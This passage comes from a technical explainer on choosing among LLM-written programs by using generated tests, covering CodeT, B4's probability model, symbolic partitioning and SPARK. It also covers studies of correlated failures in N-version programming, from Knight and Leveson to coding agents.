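2. The model drafts several programs. For each one it writes questions about possible faults, answers them and revises the program if it finds any.
3. ConVerTest scores the groups of programs as CodeT does, with the square root, and takes a program from the best group as a stand-in for a reference program. It keeps the tests that this program passes and deletes the others.

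In the square example, a squaring program would become the stand-in. The filter would delete 3 → 6 and 4 → 8, raising the validity rate from 60% to 100%. With the extra copy of the doubling program, the filter would instead delete 1 → 1, the only test that exposes the mistake. The validity rate would fall to 50%, and the doubling program would pass every remaining test.

In practice the filter helped every model. The researchers measured validity with real reference programs on BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks require many library functions, and on LBPP, a set of 161 handwritten Python problems:

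| Model | BigCodeBench-Hard, before → after filtering | LBPP, before → after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 72% → 86% | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 76% → 91% | 73% → 88% |
| Gemma (12 billion parameters) | 51% → 90% | 53% → 84% |

The filter kept between 89% and 96% of the valid tests, and the mutation score fell by at most two points.

The third step, filtering, seems to account for most of the gain in validity. When Qwen3-Coder wrote its LBPP tests in one go and did not revise its programs, the filter still raised the validity rate from 54% to 89%. Revising the programs mainly keeps the filter from deleting valid tests. Without the revisions, the share of Qwen3-Coder's valid LBPP tests that the filter kept fell from 93% to 81%, and the mutation score fell from 85% to 79%.

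Taherkhani and colleagues also examined 100 invalid tests. In 28, the model expected behaviour that the description never requested, in 19 it called a library function wrongly, and in 12 the description was ambiguous or incomplete. The filter removes a test that expects unrequested behaviour only if the chosen program does not make the same assumption. The researchers acknowledge that their method may fail when several wrong outputs are consistent with one another.

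### CodeT on newer models

Generated tests are only one way to find out whether two programs behave alike. Symbolic equivalence partitioning, a method from April 2026, uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on a symbol that stands for any allowed input. A solver then searches for a value on which two programs give different results. If one program squares its input and the other doubles it, the solver could return any number except 0 and 2. If the solver finds no difference within a time limit, the method puts the two programs in the same group. It then selects a program from the largest group.

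This avoids the problem of wrong expected outputs, but the solver can't say which of two programs is right. The method therefore begins by discarding programs that fail the examples in the problem description. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, compared it with CodeT on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests, and on 438 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest-style problems. Seven models each wrote ten programs per problem. The averages, some of them calculated from the results for each model, are:

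| Method of selection | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Symbolic partitioning without examples | 78.1% | 60.7% |
| Symbolic partitioning with examples | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Perfect selection | 87.3% | 70.4% |

On average, CodeT still closes about a third of the gap to perfect selection on both benchmarks, but the gains vary widely between models. On LiveCodeBench, it raised Phi-4-reasoning from 73.3% to 83.4% but Qwen3-14B only from 83.0% to 83.2%.

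Cho and colleagues report that symbolic partitioning was the best method, or tied for best, in 40 of 42 comparisons. Without the supplied examples, it falls slightly behind CodeT, which did not use them as a filter. The advantage in accuracy therefore appears to come from the examples. Symbolic partitioning does avoid writing tests, which took an average of more than 11 hours of GPU time per model on LiveCodeBench.

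The researchers also counted cases in which a model had written at least two correct programs but the largest group was still mostly wrong. Removing the examples raised the count from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench.

On easy benchmarks, selecting among programs written by recent models has little room to improve results. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) had three Gemini models write 50 programs per problem for HumanEval+ and MBPP+, then grouped the programs by their outputs, without expected answers. The largest group typically contained 38 to 48 of the 50 programs. On average, the method failed to select a correct program when one was available on only 1.8% of the problems in HumanEval+ and 2.7% of those in MBPP+.

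The choice of inputs mattered more than the rule for counting votes. With one of the Gemini models, accuracy on HumanEval+ was 96.5% to 97.9%, depending on the voting rule, when the model wrote inputs to cover different kinds of case, and 85.9% to 86.6% when the only inputs were the examples in the description. The remaining errors did not look random, since Jiang and colleagues counted 119 of them on just 52 problems, and 34 of these problems had errors in at least two of the 18 combinations of model, reasoning setting and benchmark.

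CodeT's results on harder tasks are mixed. Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, reran it with o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three benchmarks. CodeT improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations, by 3.0 to 5.2 points on LiveCodeBench and by 1.3 to 2.5 points on the other two benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 29.1% to 25.6%.

Taherkhani and colleagues argue that CodeT's programs and tests can all depend on one reading of the task, because they come from the same prompt. Their method, SPARK, first has another model reword the description, for example by turning an instruction into a question or changing the function's name. It then applies dual execution agreement to the programs and tests from all versions. With rewordings chosen using a different benchmark, SPARK equalled or beat CodeT in all nine comparisons. Its largest gain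 over CodeT, 4.1 points, came in the one case where CodeT did worse than no program selection, and SPARK's result there was only 0.6 points better than no selection.

In one of their examples, a program must write the mean and median of some data to a file. Given the original description, the model repeatedly headed one column "field", but the hidden tests required "key". When SPARK turned the description into a question, the model wrote "key" and passed. Agreement among the model's programs and tests could not show which heading the user wanted.

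## When agreement between unreliable tests and unreliable programs is evidence

In the square example, CodeT chose correctly among three programs but wrongly after a copy of the doubling program was added, although the tests had not changed. Two groups arrived at nearly the same small probability model, which shows when such agreement is evidence. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses it to derive a new selection method, and *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out when more tests help.

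### Four probabilities

The model describes how the pass table for one problem comes about. It uses four probabilities:

- p_s: a candidate program is correct
- p_u: a generated test is valid
- p01: a wrong program passes a valid test
- p00: a wrong program passes an invalid test

In p01 and p00, the first digit stands for the program and the second for the test, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Correct programs need no such numbers, because they pass every valid test and fail every invalid one. (This takes for granted that each input has only one acceptable output.)

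A wrong program can easily pass a valid test, since many faults only show up on particular inputs. Passing an invalid test is harder, because the program has to return the same wrong output that the test expects. Only one of the three wrong median programs did this. So p00 reflects how often programs and tests share an error.

Chen, Hong and colleagues based the four numbers in their simulations on what the open model CodeGen wrote for HumanEval: 0.2 for p_s, 0.3 for p_u, 0.4 for p01 and 0.1 for p00. Most of the tests were invalid, but wrong programs seldom passed the invalid ones.

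### What one more test is worth

Take one correct program and one wrong one, and run both on a new generated test. The correct program gains a pass on its rival if the test is valid and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 - p01). The wrong program gains one if the test is invalid and it passes anyway, which has probability (1 - p_u)p00. Otherwise both pass or both fail. The correct program's average gain per test is therefore

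μ = p_u(1 - p01) - (1 - p_u)p00

Suppose that 60% of the tests are valid, and that a wrong program passes 40% of the valid tests and 10% of the invalid ones. The correct program passes and the wrong one fails on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the tests, while the reverse happens on 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. The correct program's average lead per test, μ, is therefore 0.32, or 32 passes over 100 tests.

Now suppose that the tests and the wrong program reflect the same misreading of the problem. Only 40% of the tests are valid, and the wrong program passes half of those and 90% of the invalid ones. The correct program gains on 20% of the tests and loses on 54%, so μ is -0.34. After one test, the correct program has a 20% chance of being ahead. After 16 tests the chance is about 3%, and after 100 it is less than one in 10,000. The wrong program's lead tends to grow as tests are added, which makes it look more likely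 to be correct.

Wang and colleagues prove the general result that, as the number of tests grows, the chance that the correct program passes more of them approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative.

The validity rate alone doesn't determine the sign. Rearranging the formula shows that μ is zero when the validity rate equals p00/(1 - p01 + p00), and this break-even point varies a great deal:

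| Situation | p_u | p01 | p00 | μ | Break-even validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes vary | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 14% |
| Shared misreading | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | -0.34 | 64% |
| Squaring against doubling | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 | -0.2 | 75% |
| CodeGen on HumanEval | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 14% |

The first and third rows have the same validity rate, but the doubling program passes both invalid tests.

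Very poor tests can still help if they are wrong in different ways. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, only 7.2% of the tests that Qwen2.5-7B-Coder wrote for Codeforces problems were valid. Choosing the program that passed the most tests out of 16 still solved 9.1% of the problems, compared with 6.7% for a single program.

Fewer invalid tests can be tolerated when the answer is yes or no, and Wang and colleagues list such questions among the cases where counting passes can fail. An invalid test for a yes-or-no question must expect the only wrong answer, so every program that errs on that input passes it. If a wrong program errs on a share e of the inputs, μ becomes e(2p_u - 1), which is positive only when more than half of the tests are valid. The share needed may be higher in practice, because the model's programs may err on the same inputs for which it writes invalid tests.

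Because μ describes a single problem, its average across problems can be positive even when μ is negative on some of them. If a model interprets four problems in five correctly, with a μ of 0.32, and misinterprets the fifth, with a μ of -0.34, the average is 0.19. But as the number of tests grows, the correct program wins on four problems and loses on the fifth, so accuracy levels off at 80%.

### How many tests are enough

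If μ is positive, Wang and colleagues show that after m tests the correct program is ahead with a probability of at least about 1 - exp(-μ²m/8). For the example with μ = 0.32, this guarantee is much weaker than the probability that the model itself implies:

| Tests | Guaranteed by the bound | Guaranteed by a tighter bound | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.5% | 55.9% | 98.4% |
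| 200 | 92.3% | 99.996% | within 10^-15 of 100% |

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to be from its expected value when each quantity has a known range. One test changes the lead by -1, 0 or 1, a range of width 2, but the published proof uses a width of 4. Using the true width replaces the 8 in the formula with a 2 and gives the tighter bound. Even the tighter bound does not account for the 60% of tests in this example that leave the lead unchanged.

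The formula is therefore a poor guide to how many tests to write, but it does show that halving μ quadruples the number needed for the same guarantee.

### Many wrong programs, or many alike

The theorem compares one correct program with one wrong one, but a real pass table may contain a hundred wrong ones. In the example with μ = 0.32, a given wrong program ties with or beats the correct one 1.6% of the time after 16 tests, so among 100 wrong programs, between one and two will do so on average. Chen, Hong and colleagues prove that if wrong programs keep being added while the tests stay the same, the chance that counting passes selects a correct program falls to zero. Adding tests can offset this. With the probabilities in the example, only about four extra tests are needed each time the number of wrong programs doubles.

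CodeT has the opposite weakness. It works well when many wrong programs all behave differently, but not when a large group of them behaves alike. Suppose 10% of the programs are correct and pass 60 tests, while 20% share a mistake and pass 50. For every 100 programs, the correct group scores 10 × 60 = 600 and the wrong group scores 20 × 50 = 1,000, so CodeT chooses a wrong program. Generating more programs makes that choice more certain, though picking the program that passes the most tests would give the right answer.

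Chen, Hong and colleagues state this as a condition on p_s, under which CodeT succeeds in the long run only if correct programs are common enough. In their model, correct programs would have to be extremely rare for CodeT to fail, because the model treats each run of a wrong program as a separate draw, so two wrong programs seldom pass exactly the same tests. With nine valid tests, 21 invalid ones and CodeGen's values for p01 and p00, CodeT would fail in the long run only if fewer than about one program in 9,000 were correct. The groups of 16 and 20 wrong programs that caused CodeT to fail on HumanEval are therefore a sign that wrong programs share mistakes, which the model leaves out.

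### How B4 scores a group

B4 groups programs by the tests they pass, as CodeT does, and then assumes that one group is correct. Under that assumption, the tests the group passes are valid, the other tests are invalid, and every program outside the group is wrong. B4 scores the group by how probable the observed passes and failures would be if all this were true. It repeats this for each group and selects the one with the highest score.

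Nobody knows the four probabilities, so B4 averages over their possible values. In the square example, suppose the squaring programs are correct. The doubling program then passes two of the three valid tests. For a given p01, the probability of these results is p01²(1 - p01), which averages to 1/12 over all values of p01 from 0 to 1.

This average is a value of the Beta function, which for whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a - 1)!(b - 1)!/(a + b - 1)!. The method multiplies four of them, hence its name:

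B(n1 + 1, k1 - n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, k0 - n0 + β0) × B(n_s + α, N - n_s + 1) × B(n_u + α, M - n_u + 1)

The group contains n_s of the N programs and passes n_u of the M tests. The programs outside the group pass n1 of their k1 runs on valid tests and n0 of their k0 runs on invalid tests.

The numbers β0 and α express B4's priors, which are its assumptions about what is likely before it uses the table. Chen, Hong and colleagues measured p00 on HumanEval for five models and found that most values were close to zero, so they chose a large β0, which penalises any explanation in which wrong programs often pass invalid tests. The values of p01 were spread fairly evenly, and B4 gives them all equal prior probability. A large α favours groups with many programs and many passes, much as CodeT does. If the priors are accurate and the model's other assumptions hold, the group with the highest score is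 the most likely to be correct.

With β0 and α both set to 10, as in the worked example of Chen, Hong and colleagues, B4 scores the square example as follows:

| Programs in the table | Group supposed correct | Other programs' passes on valid tests | Other programs' passes on invalid tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squaring, one doubling | Squaring | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 5.9 × 10^-10 |
| Two squaring, one doubling | Doubling | 4 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 1.3 × 10^-11 |
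| Two squaring, two doubling | Squaring | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 6.4 × 10^-13 |
| Two squaring, two doubling | Doubling | 4 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 × 10^-11 |

B4 favors squaring by a factor of 44 when there is one doubling program, but adding a copy of that program makes it favor doubling by a factor of 16. If squaring is correct, the copy raises the number of passes by wrong programs on invalid tests from two to four. B4 counts the two extra passes as further coincidences because the pass table doesn't record that they come from a copy.

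### How much B4 gained

Chen, Hong and colleagues tested B4 only on problems for which a model had written both correct and wrong programs, since selection makes no difference to the others. The figures are therefore not comparable with CodeT's results on whole benchmarks. These are the percentages of correct selections with β0 at 100,000 and α at 1,000:

| Benchmark and model | Random choice | Most passes | CodeT | B4 |
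|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| HumanEval, code-davinci-002 | 39.2% | 57.8% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| MBPP, code-davinci-002 | 55.1% | 70.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| APPS introductory, code-davinci-002 | 36.2% | 46.4% | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| APPS competition, code-davinci-002 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

For CodeGen, picking the program that passed the most generated tests did worse than picking at random, even though CodeGen's typical values give a positive μ. That could happen if μ was negative on some problems, or if a few of the many wrong programs passed many tests by chance.

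Across all the combinations tested, three settings of B4 beat CodeT by an average of 6.1% to 7.5% in relative terms, and by 10.1% to 12.0% on problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct. For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, however, the B4 setting in the table scored 78.5%, lower than both CodeT (79.2%) and choosing the largest group (80.4%).

The best values of β0 were between 10,000 and a million, which is hard to reconcile with the model. A β0 of 100,000 is equivalent to having already seen wrong programs fail 99,999 invalid tests in a row, whereas CodeGen's wrong programs passed about one in ten invalid tests. Such a large β0 seems to work as a penalty rather than as a realistic estimate of that rate. Chen, Hong and colleagues suggest that models prone to misreading problems need a larger β0. But this prior gives p00 an average of 1/(1 + β0), so a higher rate of shared errors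 calls for a smaller β0.

Later results suggest that the priors need to fit the model in use. *ZeroCoder* (2026) used B4 to select training examples without known correct answers, and it improved further when it used a small labelled set to update the priors during training. Menet and colleagues compared B4 with counting passed test cases, using ten programs and ten test suites per problem from Qwen3-235B. Counting did better on BigCodeBench-Hard (35.4% against 33.2%) and on a set of quantum-programming tasks (63.2% against 60.6%). The two methods did equally well on LeetCode problems.

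### Partial and exact agreement

CodeT and B4 put two programs in the same group only if their results match on every test. Menet and colleagues argue that this rule discards useful information and that the share of tests on which the results match is a steadier signal.

Suppose two programs would give the same result on 90% of all the tests a model might write. On ten random tests, they match on all ten about 35% of the time. If a rule groups programs only when all their results match, whether it groups these two therefore depends largely on which tests were drawn. The share of matching results is more stable, and is at least 80% about 93% of the time.

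To measure this, Menet and colleagues use the signal-to-noise ratio, which is an estimate's squared average divided by its variance. Here the ratio is 90 for the share of matches and 0.54 for exact matching. They prove that with m test suites, the ratio for the share of matches is always at least m² times the ratio for exact matching. With the ten tests in this example, the guaranteed factor is 100 and the actual factor is 168.

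A steadier signal isn't necessarily more accurate. With five test suites per LeetCode problem, counting the individual test cases a program passed gave a much steadier signal than counting only the suites it passed completely, with a ratio of 554 compared with 5. But counting complete suites ranked the programs slightly better. Its correlation with true correctness was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for counting test cases.

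Partial agreement was usually the better way to pick one program. With programs and tests from GPT-OSS-120B, choosing at random solved 42.0% of the quantum-programming tasks, choosing by the number of complete suites passed solved 48.5%, and choosing by the number of individual test cases passed solved 54.1%. Menet and colleagues attribute the advantage of partial agreement to its steadier signal. Another likely reason is that one invalid test can make correct programs fail a whole suite, so counting complete suites may leave several programs tied at zero.

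In the same experiments, selecting programs by the generated tests they passed worked better than selecting them by how many other programs behaved the same way, for all three models and all three sets of problems. On the quantum tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, selecting by test cases solved 54.1% of the problems, compared with about 47% for agreement among programs. The two methods would have given the same results if a model's programs and tests reflected the same beliefs about a problem, because the share of programs that behave like a given one would then equal the share of test suites it passes.

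A model's tests can contain knowledge that its programs lack. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the model can choose a simple input and work out the output step by step, which is easier than finding an algorithm that works for every input. But simple inputs also let more wrong programs pass.

### Ambiguity and the limits of feedback

Instead of selecting from finished programs, a model can run a program against its tests, read the results and try again. The bound that Menet and colleagues derive applies to such attempts. Over T rounds, the total expected shortfall from a perfect solution is at most

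β√(TΓ) + TΔ

The first term covers what can be learned by running code, such as how a library function behaves. Γ measures the uncertainty about this, and β depends on the number of possible answers. The term is divided by T, so it shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Δ is the loss caused by ambiguity in the task description, which remains in every round.

To estimate Δ, Menet and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B ten rounds of feedback, either from the benchmark's hidden tests or from tests it had written itself:

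| Benchmark | Solved with hidden-test feedback | Solved with own-test feedback | Estimate of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 63.8% | 33.1% | 30.7 points |
| Quantum-programming tasks | 72.3% | 56.2% | 16.1 points |
| LeetCode problems | 72.1% | 72.1% | about 0 |

LeetCode descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs, which answer many questions about what the program should do. The gap was 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified with a different model.

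Ambiguity explains only part of the gap. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 had the same descriptions but gained almost nothing from their own tests on the same three benchmarks, including the LeetCode problems, because their tests were worse. The estimate for Qwen3-235B probably also includes some loss from poor tests, and the hidden-test figures are higher because the same tests were used for feedback and grading.

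Adding examples to the quantum tasks raised the improvement over ten rounds from 3.2 to 7.1 points, which supports the main claim. The examples came from another model that had seen the hidden tests, so they were unusually relevant.

An assistant can't measure Δ this way in ordinary use, because it has no hidden tests. Menet and colleagues propose checking how often programs from the last few rounds still behave differently. This check gave 27.1% for BigCodeBench-Hard and 11.7% for the quantum tasks, somewhat below the estimates in the table. If the figure is high, the assistant could ask the user a question. But if every attempt misreads the task in the same way, the programs agree and the figure is low.

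### Where the assumptions fail

Under the model, every wrong program has the same chance of passing a valid test, but the tests an AI system tends to write almost never catch some faults. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a task with two lists, in which a program must be able to copy one list onto the other. One wrong program instead made both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. A test can expose this fault only if it copies a list, changes one of the two and then reads the other. The 16 generated tests were too short to do all three, and the program passed all of them, though it failed four of the eight supplied tests. For this program p01 was effectively 1, so μ could not be positive, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

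The tests must also be independent of one another, but they need not all come from the same source. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) extends the analysis to a pool of tests written for different candidate programs. However, *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that a model that sees a faulty program before writing tests tends to copy the program's faults into them, which raises p00 for that program.

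B4 also assumes that the programs are independent of one another. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a case in which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of the same underlying mistake. Programs can therefore have different rows in a pass table without having gone wrong independently.

The assumption that all correct programs pass the same tests fails when a problem has several acceptable outputs. Suppose a program must find two positions in a list whose numbers add up to 6. For the list 1, 5, 2, 4, positions 1 and 2 are right, and so are positions 3 and 4. A test that expects positions 1 and 2 fails a correct program that searches from the end of the list, but passes a wrong program that compares only neighbouring numbers. Whether the test counts as valid also depends on which correct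 program is used as the reference.

This can reverse the sign of μ. In the example with μ = 0.32, suppose a correct program returns the particular answer a test expects only 40% of the time, and the wrong program's pass rates stay the same. The two programs then pass tests with an acceptable expected output equally often. Only the wrong program can pass the remaining tests, so μ falls to -0.04. Correct programs with different answers also end up in different groups, and B4 counts all but one of these groups as wrong.

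*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) suggests a way to spot such tests when some programs are known to be correct. If several different tests reject the same family of programs, the programs are probably faulty. If a single test rejects many correct programs, the test is more likely to be ambiguous or outside the specification. In the task with two positions, the test can be fixed by replacing the expected output with the condition that the positions are different and the numbers there add up to 6. Every correct program then passes, whichever pair it finds.

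## Whether separately generated programs make the same mistakes

CodeT and B4 work best when wrong programs make different mistakes. N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, relies on a similar assumption. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer then runs all the versions on every input and uses the output that most of them give.

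Comparing the outputs of several versions of a program works very well if the versions fail independently. If each of three such versions fails on one input in 1,000, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes several early uses. For example, Sweden's state railways ran two versions of the software that controlled signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the versions disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to use two versions as pseudo-oracles for each other and accept any output on which they agreed.

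### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently by asking 27 students at two American universities to write the same program in Pascal. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Including intermediate results, it produced 241 yes-or-no outputs.

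Each student's program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set might have removed a shared fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its repetition, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

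Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so by chance the two would probably not have failed on even one input in common.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry and thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

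### The same task for coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents, systems that let a language model write files, run code and revise its work. They used five agent systems with a total of 23 models and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the 69 resulting configurations wrote one program.

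Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Among the rest, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed.

To calculate how often failures would coincide by chance, start with the share of inputs on which each program fails, p1, p2 and so on. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

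P0 = (1 - p1)(1 - p2) ... (1 - p48)

The probability that exactly one fails, P1, is the sum of 48 terms, one for each program. Each term is the probability that this program fails and the other 47 succeed. The probability that two or more fail is therefore 1 - P0 - P1, and multiplying it by a million gives the expected number of inputs:

| Programs | Number of programs | Expected inputs with two or more failures | Observed |
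|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

The Rust figures fit eight programs that each failed on 419 inputs and nine that never failed. By chance, any two of the eight would both fail on an average of 419 × 419 / 1,000,000 = 0.18 inputs. The 28 possible pairs give an expected total of 4.9. The observed number was 419 because all eight programs failed on the same inputs.

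For the whole group, the expected count is 115.36, and its standard deviation is the square root of that, about 10.7. The observed count of 429 is 29.20 standard deviations above the expected count, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

The gap would be even wider without the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Because it failed so often, it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Without it, the expected count is about 31. Shape of Code gets different expected counts for the three languages (57 for Python and 6 each for Rust and Pascal) but reaches the same conclusion.

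### The wrong circle

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many found the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger.

For the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2), the smallest enclosing circle has its centre at (4, 0) and a radius of 4, while the circumcircle has its centre at (4, -3) and a radius of 5. If the condition is whether the points fit in a circle of radius 4.5, the correct answer is yes, but a program that uses the circumcircle returns no. The mistake doesn't affect the answer when the three points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, because the two circles are then the same.

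This mistake affected only 419 of the million inputs, so a program that contains it has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on these 419 inputs and two others failing together on another ten. Of the 18 programs, eight were in Rust, five in Python and five in Pascal.

Changing the language didn't remove the mistake, because a program can calculate the wrong circle in any language. Using a different agent didn't reliably remove it either. Agents from different companies use models with overlapping training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible cause of shared failures. But none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so the choice of agent may still matter.

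Two conditions that test whether an angle differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount caused a different problem. A program can measure the inside angle, from 0 to 180 degrees, or allow angles up to 360 degrees and compare with a threshold above 180. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so they can give different answers near the threshold. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and failed on some inputs near the threshold.

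Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explains the errors in the angle conditions reasonably well, since the reference program's answer there depends on a choice the specification leaves open. It explains those in the circle conditions less well, because there is only one right answer to whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

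### What voting gained

Next, Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and counted an input as a failure if at least two of the three programs failed on it. The second row of this table excludes the worst program, and its figures are calculated from the pattern of failures above:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures, all 48 programs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
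| Average failures, without the worst program | 173 | 123 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting appears to cut failures by about two thirds, but much of that reduction comes from outvoting one bad program. Among the other 47 programs, voting cuts failures by only 29%.

Nearly all of the remaining failures come from the circle mistake. If 18 programs make it, 5,406 of the groups contain at least two of them, and each of these groups fails on all 419 inputs. A random program then has a 37.5% chance of containing the mistake, and a random group has a 31% chance of returning the resulting wrong answer by majority vote. Voting was therefore good at removing faults that only one program had, but it did little to reduce failures from the most common fault.

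### Different models, languages and programmers

The launch program is a single task, and each configuration wrote it only once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) used 224 contest-style problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers generated five programs for each combination and discarded any that failed three basic tests.

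The researchers compared programs in pairs. If two programs fail F1 and F2 of T tests, the average number of shared failures expected by chance is F1 × F2 / T. The researchers subtracted this from the observed number of shared failures and divided the result by the standard deviation expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, 0.9 shared failures are expected by chance, and failing the same three gives a score of 3. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

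Again, voting brought some benefit. Single programs passed every test for their problem 88% of the time on average, compared with 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Independent failures would have allowed a much larger gain. The share of it that groups of three achieved depended mainly on whether they used different models:

| What varied | Programs alike in this respect | Programs not all alike |
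|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 41% | 44% |

The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%, so adding weaker models to a strong one can make the result worse.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) covers only three contest problems but has thousands of programs for each. Fourteen models wrote some of the programs, and people had submitted the others to a contest website years earlier. The researchers counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. This measure suits a safety system that either program can shut down, but someone choosing between two programs that disagree still has to know which is right.

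Their measure is the failure rate of single programs divided by the failure rate of pairs. If single programs fail on one input in 10,000 and failures are independent, pairs fail on one in 100 million, which is an improvement by a factor of 10,000. The measured factors for two of the problems were:

| Pair | 3n+1, single programs fail on 1 input in 10,000 | Factovisors, single programs fail on 1 input in 100,000 |
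|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one worked best in both cases. But even these pairs were far from independent on Factovisors, the problem of deciding whether one number divides the factorial of another.

People and models can find different inputs difficult, as in the 3n+1 problem. The program receives two numbers and must find the longest number sequence that starts anywhere between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. Exactly 3,725 of the inputs have the larger number first, so many people probably assumed the smaller would come first. The open models in the study also had trouble with 3,725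 inputs, presumably the same ones.

Programs can fail on the same inputs even without a shared misunderstanding, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in a 1985 analysis, which Almeida and colleagues use. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that every program independently fails on 10% of these and on nothing else. Each program fails on one input in 1,000, and two programs fail together on one in 10,000. If all inputs were equally hard and each program still failed on one in 1,000, two programs would fail together on only one in a million. This effect may partly explain the scores in the study of 224 problems, although analysing edge cases separately reduced it.

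The two July studies disagree about how much mixing programming languages helps. Nogueira and colleagues found a moderate benefit, while Almeida and colleagues describe it as large. On the 3n+1 problem, Almeida and colleagues report an improvement factor of 44,378 for pairs of C++ and Java programs written by models, compared with 193 for those written by humans. At that failure rate, programs that failed independently would have a factor of only 20,000.

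Such large factors need caution. One combination of human programs and programs from open models reached a factor of 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues obtain these factors by removing less reliable programs until the average failure rate is very low, and they warn that a single type of fault can then dominate the result. The study of 224 problems is therefore a better guide to the usual benefit. Changing the programming language probably helps with faults that depend on the language, such as running out of memory for local variables, but not with a wrong formula like the one for the circle.

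### Errors shared between tests and programs

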